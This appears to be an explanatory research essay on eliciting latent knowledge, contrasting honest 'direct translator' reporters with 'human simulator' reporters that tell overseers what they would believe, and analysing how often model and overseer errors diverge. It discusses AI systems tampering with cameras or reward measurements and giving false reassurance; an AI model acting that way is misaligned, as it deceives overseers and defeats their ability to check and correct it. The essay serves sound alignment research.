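# Detecting AI reporters that simulate human beliefs when the model knows little more than its overseers

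## The problem of a reporter that says what people would believe

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot observe. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its standard example. The obvious approach is to ask the system questions whose answers people already know, and to reward right answers. However, a system can pass this training equally well by reporting what it has worked out or by working out what a person would believe and reporting that.

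### A vault, a camera and a diamond

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system is built around a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the outcomes in predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video should look good to people.

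Some of these sequences are easy to follow, but many are far too complicated. Since the search selects for how the video looks, it will accept a sequence that loses the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or one that interferes with the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The person watching sees a diamond and gives a good rating, so training makes the vault more likely to help thieves who do this.

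The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and his co-authors think that is sensible, but they expect it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they dislike the idea of the owner endlessly adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. They would rather ask the predictor, and there is reason to think it has the answer. Suppose a thief props a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must in some way represent the screen, and probably what happened behind it. In this subject, saying that a predictor "knows" something means roughly that it represents it in this way, and implies nothing about consciousness.

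### Two ways to answer one question

Developers question the predictor by attaching a second output, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter's *overseers* are the people who write its training answers and check its replies, along with any tools they use. They write answers only for situations they are sure about. For instance, they let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for anyone to spot. Developers hope that a reporter which answers these easy questions correctly will keep answering honestly in harder situations.

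The report uses a simplified picture throughout to show what the reporter might learn instead. In it, the predictor and the overseer each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variable depends on which. Each fixes the variables it has observed and computes probabilities for the rest. The two nets may contain different variables. The overseer's might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

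A *direct translator* is a reporter that performs this mapping. It goes through the predictor's points in space, finds where the diamond is, and sets the overseer's variable to match. A *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted rest of the video from the predictor. It then applies the overseer's own reasoning to them and gives the resulting answer.

In simple cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" Suppose a thief approaches, the vault shuts a steel door, the thief gives up, and the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal. The direct translator answers yes because the diamond is at the pedestal in the predictor's net. The human simulator answers yes because a person who saw the door close and the diamond sitting there would believe it was safe. The two also agree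 when the tampering is clumsy. If somebody carries the diamond out in full view and then hangs a picture over the lens, a person watching would know it had gone, and both reporters answer no.

Suppose the search finds a plan that no person can see through. A long series of unreadable machine settings ends with the diamond in a thief's pack and the camera still showing an undisturbed pedestal. The predictor forecast that picture because its net represents the theft and the tampering. Asked whether the diamond is safe, the direct translator finds it in the pack and answers no. The human simulator answers yes, because a person given only the video and the settings would conclude that the diamond was safe. An owner who relies on that answer gains nothing by asking, since the search is again free to choose plans that fool people.

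### Why labels made by people do not settle it

In situation *x*, the predictor's belief about the answer, put into human terms, is *m(x)*, and the overseer's belief after seeing the video and the actions is *h(x)*. The direct translator answers *m(x)* and the human simulator answers *h(x)*. The overseer writes the training labels, so the label is also *h(x)*. Training penalises a reporter for departing from the label, so it penalises the translator exactly when *m(x)* and *h(x)* differ and never penalises a good simulator.

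When the overseer and the predictor are both right, *m(x)* equals *h(x)* and neither reporter incurs a penalty. Adding any number of labels of this kind would not favor either one, so which reporter training produces depends on something else, such as which is simpler or needs less computation.

Labelling mistakes break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose that in five of 10,000 labelled questions, the thief used a type of fake that the predictor represents correctly but the overseer always takes for a real diamond. Training then marks five of the direct translator's answers as wrong and none of the human simulator's, because the simulator reproduces the overseer's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues remark that the simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", given that a human did produce them. They mostly set label errors aside because they expect that care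 could make them rare enough to tolerate.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both points. It models the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph of chance events, decisions and rewards, in which an evaluator scores the agent's answers. The paper calls a mistake "learnable" if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If such mistakes occur in training, every agent that maximises the training reward simulates the evaluator. An overseer who mislabels one example in twenty at random doesn't make learnable mistakes, because the most likely label is still the true one. But an overseer who always falls for the same fake teaches the model to simulate.

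Their other theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. They illustrate it with a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's accurate labels, and is later given code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on the new code. The theorem states that a training method with no preference between equally capable agents *may* produce the simulator, which says what the engineer would say. So no such method is guaranteed to avoid the simulator, but the theorem doesn't estimate how often it would result.

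Christiano and colleagues consider getting labels for harder cases by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive the overseer, and then label the result from inside knowledge. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the overseer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing amiss. A reporter that simulates this overseer would get the question wrong, so the label would count against it. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred, would match the operator's labels every time. It would fail later, on an attack that depends on some fact about transistors that no human knows. Giving the overseers AI assistants would let them catch more attacks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a gap could remain between what the overseers understand and what the model knows.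 "Human simulator" therefore also covers a reporter that imitates the best judgement people can reach with the help they have.

### What the report counts as a failure

To show that a method has failed, the report requires an unambiguously bad answer from a model that knows better. First, the model must understand the question, and it is enough that it can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions about "diamond" and "room". Second, the answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete. Third, the model must know the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event took place. The SmartVault case meets all three conditions. A predictor that forecasts a diamond on screen *because* a fake will replace the real one has what it needs to answer no when asked whether the diamond is still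 in the room.

The reporter only has to be right about clear cases. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is clearly robbery, but if someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, the reporter may answer either way. The reporter also does not have to explain a theft that relies on physics its overseers have never heard of, as long as it does not tell them the diamond is still there. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this "narrow" elicitation and suggests it may be enough for safety, because people mostly need to know whether they are safe and whether what they see is real.

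The weak point is the word "knows", for which Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition. They leave the verdict to human judgement, which seems tolerable while the examples are as blatant as a stolen diamond. Friedl and colleagues give more exact definitions. An answer is honest if the agent's own model of the world ranks it as most probable, and truthful if it is correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally give an offside decision that is honest but wrong. By the same reasoning, a reporter that passes on the predictor's own error has not failed. However, these definitions assume that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, which removes the translation problem that the SmartVault example was largely meant to illustrate.

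### The worst-case standard

The report judges training methods by a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's story must be coherent and physically possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. For example, if a predictor could happen to work by inference in a Bayes net, a method must work in that case "regardless of how likely that is". Under this worst-case standard, the method should work however training shapes the model's internals. It should also add only a little to the cost of training, since developers in a hurry would skip an expensive safeguard.

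Christiano defended the standard more generally in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for stopping an AI system from deceiving its developers depend on facts about what neural networks tend to learn and how that changes as they grow. He wanted methods that work whatever those facts turn out to be. The 2021 report adds that a technique which depends on people keeping up with the AI could work at human level and fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to invent a replacement. The standard also lets researchers test an idea against a toy case on paper, which takes far less time than an experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

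A method can fail the worst-case standard and still work on the systems people actually build. Suppose a method would yield a direct translator in 99 out of 100 plausible ways that training might go. The one remaining case means it fails the standard, but a developer with nothing better might still find it useful.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then checked how much of that belief a single direct request for a probability would have revealed. For the best models, that one answer recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. Weaker models did significantly worse. This is encouraging for asking models directly, but it does not rule out a human simulator, because the belief was inferred from the model's outputs, and a model whose outputs all followed human opinion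 could look just as consistent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the distinction between the two reporters for language models and uses it as the starting point for a practical training method. The method varies the quality of oversight during training, aiming to make the model behave in use as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Christiano and colleagues write that if they were given a powerful AI system and little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and distrust any action if even one of them reported tampering. They thought this might well work in straightforward cases but expected it to fail for large models that run their own internal optimisation. They also report that some people who expect alignment to go well think developers could stop at weaker systems that people can still check, and use those to help align stronger ones.

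## The argument from a small knowledge gap, premise by premise

A developer who stops at weaker systems still has to ask them questions, and any of those systems might be a human simulator. One reply is that this would matter little if the system knew little more than the people questioning it. An owner who can spot nearly every trick that the predictor can spot will nearly always get the same answer from a human simulator as from an honest reporter. In the remaining cases, somebody can inspect the vault in person.

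Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The model knows little more than its overseers.
2. Its beliefs therefore rarely differ from theirs.
3. Where they do differ, a careful check can settle the question.
4. The results of these checks show which reporter the developers have trained.
5. Once developers catch a human simulator, they can correct it.

"Little more" refers to the *knowledge gap*, the set of questions that the model answers correctly but the overseer does not, weighted by how often they arise. A *disagreement case* is a question on which the model's belief *m(x)* differs from the overseer's first belief *h(x)*. A *careful check* is any slower or better-informed judgement that can overturn that first belief, such as a visit to the vault or a week's work by an expert.

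This list is a reconstruction, since no single source seems to state the whole argument. The parts come mostly from researchers discussing how to get useful work out of AI systems near human level, and some of those researchers were defending a different claim from the one used here.

### Where each premise comes from

Whether premise 1 holds depends partly on which systems developers choose to use. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that an AI system could do valuable alignment research without being smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many things at once. Developers who accept this can try to use only systems that know little more than their overseers.

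However, similar ability does not guarantee a small knowledge gap. A trusted operator who plans a trick knows more about it than an equally clever overseer, and an AI system could too. In *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a system that has tampered with the measurements behind its own reward has important information its overseer lacks. Their best guess is that this is the most important and tractable kind of elicitation problem. So premise 1 has to cover what the model knows about its own actions as well as its general capability.

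The closest match to premise 2 is a comment on Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Christiano wanted to test whether a model that learns to be honest on questions people can check stays honest on questions they can't. The commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80% but saw a different reason for optimism, saying that the set of decisions on which people never get the right answer is "small to none". AI systems could help people reach the right answer by summarising the arguments on both sides, producing scientific insights that people can evaluate directly, or guiding them through a series of smaller questions.

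This supports premise 3 better than it supports premise 2. An overseer might at first get one question in five wrong, but get nearly all the questions right after enough work and assistance. Disagreement cases would then be common, but careful checks could settle them. Leike's post also supports premise 3. He writes that evaluation is often easier than generation, and that he finds it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one.

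Premise 4 relies on the contrast that Christiano and colleagues drew between the two reporters. Suppose the overseer believes the diamond is safe, the predictor represents a theft, and an inspector finds a fake on the pedestal. If the reporter said the diamond was safe, it reported the overseer's belief rather than the predictor's. But the inspection alone shows only that the diamond is gone. A direct translator would also have said "safe" if the fake had fooled the predictor. Developers therefore need separate evidence of what the predictor believed, such as a forecast that makes sense only if the theft took place.

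A right answer is ambiguous too, because the reporter might be simulating a careful inspector instead of the overseer's first belief.

On premise 5, developers could take the cases that exposed the simulator, label them with the careful answers, and train again. Christiano and colleagues discuss a related repair for labelling mistakes. If a few bad labels are enough to make training favour the simulator, those examples must have an unusually large influence on the reporter, so developers may be able to find them automatically and relabel or discard them. Christiano and colleagues also roughly estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training should tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

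That repair assumes training would favour the direct translator once the bad labels were gone. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano recalls trying to modify training to remove two advantages of the simulator: the labels contain predictable mistakes, and the model may already have machinery for predicting people. He did not think he had succeeded, though he was fairly optimistic that some approach could. He also expected that there would be many other ways the training could fail. Premise 5 is therefore less well supported than the claim that people can check a disputed answer.

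### A harmless simulator and a detectable one

The premises lead to two different conclusions. The first, *Harmless*, is that a human simulator would seldom mislead its overseers. It follows from premises 1 and 2, even if nobody checks anything. The second, *Detectable*, is that developers would catch a human simulator. It requires premises 3 and 4, as well as enough disagreement cases for the developers' checks to find some.

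The two conclusions differ more as disagreement becomes rarer. Suppose a reporter answers a million questions, and developers carefully check 200 of them at random. Suppose also, pessimistically, that the overseer is wrong in every case of disagreement.

| Share of questions that are disagreement cases | Answers in a million on which a simulator misleads | Disagreement cases expected in 200 checks |
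|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.02 |

A smaller gap makes Harmless more plausible but Detectable less plausible. At a 5% disagreement rate, the simulator misleads people often, and developers should notice quickly. At 0.01%, it misleads them 100 times in a million, but developers would have to repeat the whole exercise about 50 times before they could expect to see one disagreement case.

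Disagreements can be too rare to show up in the checks but still matter, so it seems too quick to defend the argument by saying that common disagreements will show up and rare ones won't matter. At 0.1%, the 200 checks will most likely contain no disagreement case, while the simulator gives 1,000 misleading answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answers are about. A thousand mistakes about the lighting in the vault would do the owner very little harm, but a single mistake about whether the diamond is there could lead to its loss. Developers can improve their chances of finding disagreement cases by searching for them instead of sampling at random, but then Detectable depends on how good their search is.

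### Two hopes about how alignment might go well

Christiano and colleagues describe the outlook that the small-gap argument supports, though they do not make the argument themselves. They write that people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to hold one of two hopes, at least implicitly.

One hope is that eliciting latent knowledge will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. Training on questions that people can answer confidently might carry over to harder ones. Or another method might work, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a network's reasoning by examining its internal computation.

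The other hope is that, although superintelligent systems would eventually pose the problem, developers would train only weaker systems, which would help bring about a more stable situation, perhaps by solving alignment themselves. Developers would train these systems using methods that break tasks down into pieces people can understand. Examples are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Developers might add interpretability to reduce the risk of deception.

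Nobody the three had spoken to was content to leave the problem unsolved forever. As an example of what that could mean, the three describe AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania while people can't tell whether the factory is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone.

The small-gap argument belongs with the hope about weaker systems. If honesty carried over to questions of any difficulty, developers wouldn't need to keep the gap small. If they do use only weaker systems, they still need to address the possibility that one of those systems has learned to tell people what they would believe anyway.

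In 2021, Christiano had the impression, from seven years of conversations, that a large fraction of optimists expected to find a way to make sufficiently smart models report their beliefs honestly. Recent experiments give that expectation only limited support. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. Some use no human labels, and others train on easy questions and rely on the model to generalise to hard ones. The researchers also tried combining the two approaches and training ensembles of predictors. These new methods sometimes did better, but no technique did reliably well on all three challenges they set.

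This is not much evidence against the plan of keeping to weaker systems, because that plan tries to stay within what people can supervise. Christiano and the commenter likewise agreed in 2021 that if honesty failed to generalise in his proposed experiments, that would be evidence against optimism about generalisation but not against optimism about assisted human oversight.

Christiano added that people could hope to play "a quantitative/empirical game" of getting a lot of useful work out of AI before this kind of oversight broke down. The small-gap argument has a similar purpose, though he was more interested in finding an approach that would scale indefinitely. Theory may be useful on either plan. The 2021 report suggests that if developers knew where elicitation fails, they would know how far to trust debate and similar methods.

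### What bootstrapping needs

*Bootstrapping* means using weaker, well-checked AI systems to help align stronger ones. Leike argues for this approach in a 2022 post, where he proposes a "minimal viable product", the simplest AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He asks what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. The system would not need access to the open internet. It also would not have to tell people everything it knew about a topic, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful.

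OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan: a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever would figure out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent systems.

Such a plan requires far less of a reporter than the worst-case standard does. The reporter has to answer honestly only for a limited period, and only in systems that are good enough to help with research but do not yet know much that their overseers can't check. Christiano and colleagues warn that the method may fail soon after systems reach human level, but the plan can still work if a better method is ready by then.

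Leike's tolerance for a system that withholds information does not extend to false reassurance. An assistant that mentions only half of what it knows can still be useful. But suppose researchers ask a human simulator whether a new training method has a dangerous flaw. It will say no whenever they would see no flaw themselves, and they may mistake this copy of their own opinion for a second opinion. If they then use the method on a much stronger system, one misleading answer could do great damage. Bootstrapping therefore can't rest on Harmless alone unless the rare mistakes also do little damage.

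A research proposal is also harder to check carefully than a diamond. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), a discussion of Leike's post on the Alignment Forum, one critic objected that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Another participant illustrated the worry with made-up numbers, supposing that 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and only 2^100 of them would work. Choosing the most promising-looking texts does nothing to separate those that would work from the rest.

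One person replied that this count would be just as strong a reason to reject proposals written by people. They thought fooling reviewers is easier than doing good work when reviewers have little time, but that good work soon becomes easier when evaluations are long and critics are well informed. Leike doubted that people could reject every bad proposal, though he didn't rule it out for the first useful systems. He was more optimistic about reviewers with AI assistance.

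The participants also argued over cryptography. One guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and added that nobody can yet prove AES secure. Another had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Both could be right, because judging a particular cipher may be easier than designing it once a field has spent decades learning what to look for. Alignment is a younger field, so the small-gap argument probably supports bootstrapping better on concrete questions, such as whether an experiment ran as described, than on whether a whole proposal is sound.

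Bootstrapping also assumes that a system good enough to help with research does not know far more than its overseers in any particular area, and that models become useful for this work before they begin to deceive people deliberately.

The length of the useful period is also uncertain. Leike acknowledged that a system that could speed up alignment research might speed up AI progress even more, because much of the daily work is the same. He thought AI research would very likely be automated anyway, in which case his plan might not change the overall pace. One participant in the forum discussion gave roughly even odds that AI systems would become better than people at advancing AI before they made progress on alignment.

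## How often a model and an overseer of similar accuracy disagree

Contrary to Premise 2, similar accuracy doesn't imply that a model and an overseer rarely disagree. If the overseer answers 90% of questions correctly and the model answers 92% correctly, those scores show how many questions each gets wrong, but the number of disagreements also depends on whether they get the same questions wrong.

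### The arithmetic for yes-or-no questions

Let *e_h* be the share of questions on which the overseer is wrong, and *e_m* the share on which the model is wrong. The *joint error rate*, *b*, is the share on which both are wrong. The overseer alone is then wrong on *e_h* − *b* of the questions, and the model alone on *e_m* − *b*. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are wrong. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which gives the disagreement rate:

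*D* = *e_h* + *e_m* − 2*b*

Suppose the overseer is wrong on 10% of questions and the model on 8%. The joint error rate can't exceed the model's own error rate, so it is between zero and 8%, and *D* is between 2% and 18%. In general, the lower limit of *D* is the difference between the two error rates, and the upper limit is their sum, provided the sum is no more than 100%.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong (*b*) | Only the model right | Only the overseer right | *D* |
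|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer makes all of the model's errors too | 8% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Half of the overseer's errors are shared | 5% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| The errors are independent | 0.8% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 16.4% |
| No errors are shared | 0% | 10% | 8% | 18% |

Independence means that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, so *b* is 10% of 8%. Premise 2 seems to assume something like the top row, where the model knows everything the overseer knows and a little more. The two scores don't make that row more likely than the others.

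A model and an overseer of similar accuracy would rarely disagree if both had low error rates. If the overseer were wrong on 1% of questions and the model on 0.8%, they could disagree on at most 1.8%, even if they never erred on the same question. This limit comes from both being nearly always right, not from their similar accuracy, so two mediocre judges with identical scores may disagree often.

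Researchers often report the overlap as a correlation, ρ, between the two sets of errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the conversion for a pair of language models, and the algebra is the same for a person and a model:

*b* = *e_h* *e_m* + ρ √(*e_h*(1 − *e_h*) *e_m*(1 − *e_m*))

With error rates of 10% and 8%, the joint error rate is 0.8% plus about 8.1% times ρ, the correlation between the errors. A joint error rate of 5% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.52.

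### The disagreements that matter for honesty

When *b* is 5% and *D* is 8%, the knowledge gap is the 5% of questions on which only the model is right. On those questions, a human simulator would repeat the overseer's mistake.

On the other 3% of questions, the overseer is right and the model is wrong. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from Japanese quizzes: 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a question that GPT-4o often answered with "torch". On such questions the direct translator gives an honest but false answer, while the human simulator gives the true one. The simulator doesn't withhold any knowledge from the overseer in these cases, but they can still help developers work out which reporter they have. A random check of 200 questions should turn up about 16 disagreements of both kinds combined.

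Comparing the two reporters' accuracy would therefore understate the problem. The direct translator is right on 92% of questions and the simulator on 90%, a difference of two points. On 5% of questions, the simulator is wrong where the model is right, but most of this loss is offset by another 3% on which the simulator is right and the model is wrong.

The knowledge gap equals *e_h* − *b*, so a developer can't close it just by choosing a less accurate model. Suppose the model were wrong on 12% of questions, more than the overseer, and both were still wrong on 5%. The model would still be right and the overseer wrong on 5% of questions. The gap shrinks only if the overseer is more accurate or shares more of the model's errors. Sharing more errors is hardly an improvement, because then neither has the right answer to those questions.

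### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, the overseer and the model can both be wrong and still disagree. Let *s* be the share of joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer. The disagreement rate becomes:

*D* = *e_h* + *e_m* − *b*(1 + *s*)

For yes-or-no questions, *s* is 1, which gives the earlier formula. With *b* at 5%, *D* rises from 8% to 13% as *s* falls from 1 to 0. Even if the overseer is wrong on every question the model gets wrong, *D* could be as high as 10%, compared with 2% when *s* is 1.

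*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured *s* for pairs of language models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. If those values held for the overseer and the model in the example, *D* would be 10% or 11%.

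Disagreement can be much more common when people and models write their own answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and language models. In 46% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, an individual physician and the model ranked the correct diagnosis differently or only one of them listed it.

The extra disagreements don't enlarge the knowledge gap, since the model is wrong in all of them, but they make a simulator's answers differ from the model's beliefs more often. Such answers are dishonest even when the model's beliefs are false.

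### Models compared with other models

Much of the research on shared errors compares language models only with each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among 130 models on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers calculated how likely each pair was to choose the same option and subtracted the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They scaled the result so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

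One study sorted models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. They were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they had different developers and architectures. Their data covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions and 71 models answering 14,042. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. People rated some of the pairs too, but the researchers treated those ratings as correct, so the test doesn't show whether people and models make the same mistakes.

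These results may not support premise 2, because they may show only that capable language models converge, not that capable judges in general do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but 0.07 for a leading model paired with an open-weight one. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

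These findings matter when developers use one model to oversee another. The two models will probably disagree less than a person and a model would, partly because they share mistakes that neither can point out. Choosing an overseer from a different model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and also trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%), and with another type it was slightly higher.

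### People compared with models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on premise 2. The researchers asked people and AI models 3,957 questions that resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as checking facts, judging whether an agent's plan was safe and spotting deception. For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters. People were right on 62.5% of questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%.

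| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People's and Sonnet's scores differ by less than three points, but on 28.2% of the questions exactly one of them was right. This is a minimum for *D*, because some questions had more than two answers, so both could be wrong and still disagree. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 46%, so people and Sonnet got many of the same questions wrong. The results for Google's Gemini were similar, with exactly one right on 27.4%.

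These rates are probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they recruited raters online instead of using experts. When each side gets more than a third of questions wrong, the two can disagree often. The correlation between their errors may be a better guide. It was about 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. In the running example, a correlation of 0.41 gives a joint error rate of 4.1% and a *D* of 9.7%, nearly five times the minimum. The correlation may differ on easier questions or with better overseers.

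The same study shows that *D* can change substantially while accuracy hardly changes. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. These figures imply that exactly one of the two, rater or Sonnet, was right on about 18% of questions instead of 28%. The researchers can't be sure that the assistance caused the change, because they didn't establish that raters were assigned to conditions at random. If the assistance did cause it, it moved the raters' beliefs closer to the model's without making them more accurate.

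Detecting cancer on a mammogram is close to a yes-or-no question. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared AI software with radiologists on 454 mammograms from women who had a second cancer. The software detected 59.7% of the cancers and the radiologists 53.5%, a difference of 6.2 points. They disagreed on 22.9% of the cancers, with 66 found only by the software and 38 only by the radiologists. Since every woman had cancer, these figures don't measure false alarms.

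Sometimes overseers also miss the cases a model misses, as premise 2 requires. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two groups of physicians on 40 cases. The model missed four, and most physicians in both groups missed the same four when working without its help. Disagreement was therefore as low as the difference in scores allowed. But that difference was large, because the model was right on 13 cases that most physicians in both groups got wrong, a knowledge gap of about a third of the cases.

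People and models can also make the same kind of mistake on different questions. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Both people and models tended to settle for rules that were too simple, and their most common error was to base the rule on the wrong feature. But they often failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. Three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which probably explains some of the difference. Making the same kinds of mistake affects *D* only if the mistakes fall on the same questions.

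Research on image recognition uses a measure called error consistency, or κ, which is 0 when two judges' errors are independent and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. For yes-or-no questions, *D* is (1 − κ) times the disagreement rate under independence. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and vision models. In the running example, these values give a *D* between 9% and 14%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 vision models with human observers. It confirmed that people resembled each other more than the models resembled people, although many differences between individual models were too small to trust.

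Other studies find more overlap. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 open-weight language models were inconsistent in similar ways on everyday reasoning problems, where changing one word could change how well both did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found that human and model errors correlate positively in forecasting and in predicting the results of social science studies. Prompting a model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. So a realistic assumption for premise 2 lies between independent errors, which is too pessimistic, and complete nesting, which is too optimistic.

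These studies may overstate how often the two *reporters* would differ, because people make slips, and a simulator that gives the answer a person would most likely believe would not reproduce slips it can't predict. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reviewer attributed 244 of 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the rater rather than faults in the question. If many of those were momentary lapses, a simulator would avoid them, and its answers would be closer to the direct translator's. Taking the most common of three answers, as Shi and colleagues did, removes some lapses but probably not all.

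### Why a small average gap can hide a large one

The weights a benchmark gives to questions may be quite different from their weights in use. Suppose the overseer and the model in the running example answer 10,000 benchmark questions about the vault, with *b* at 5%. The overseer makes 1,000 errors and the model makes 800. They share 500 of these errors. The average knowledge gap is 5%.

Now suppose that 200 of the questions ask whether somebody has tampered with the camera. The overseer gets 120 of these wrong. The model gets 20 wrong, all of which the overseer also gets wrong. The knowledge gap on tampering is therefore 100 questions in 200, or 50%, while the gap on the remaining 9,800 questions is about 4%. The benchmark average of 5% is correct, but it mostly reflects the routine questions and is a poor estimate of the gap on tampering.

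If a fifth of the questions in use were about tampering, the average gap would be about 13%, even though the model and the overseer would each answer every question as before. Tampering questions could easily be that common if the system searches for plans that look good to people. Even an average weighted by the right frequencies would not reflect how much harm each mistake does.

Averages from real tests hide such differences partly because people and models have different strengths. The raters in *Humanity's First Exam* did worst on mathematics and best on questions about images, while 18 models showed the reverse order. Overall scores can then be nearly equal because each side's advantages offset the other's.

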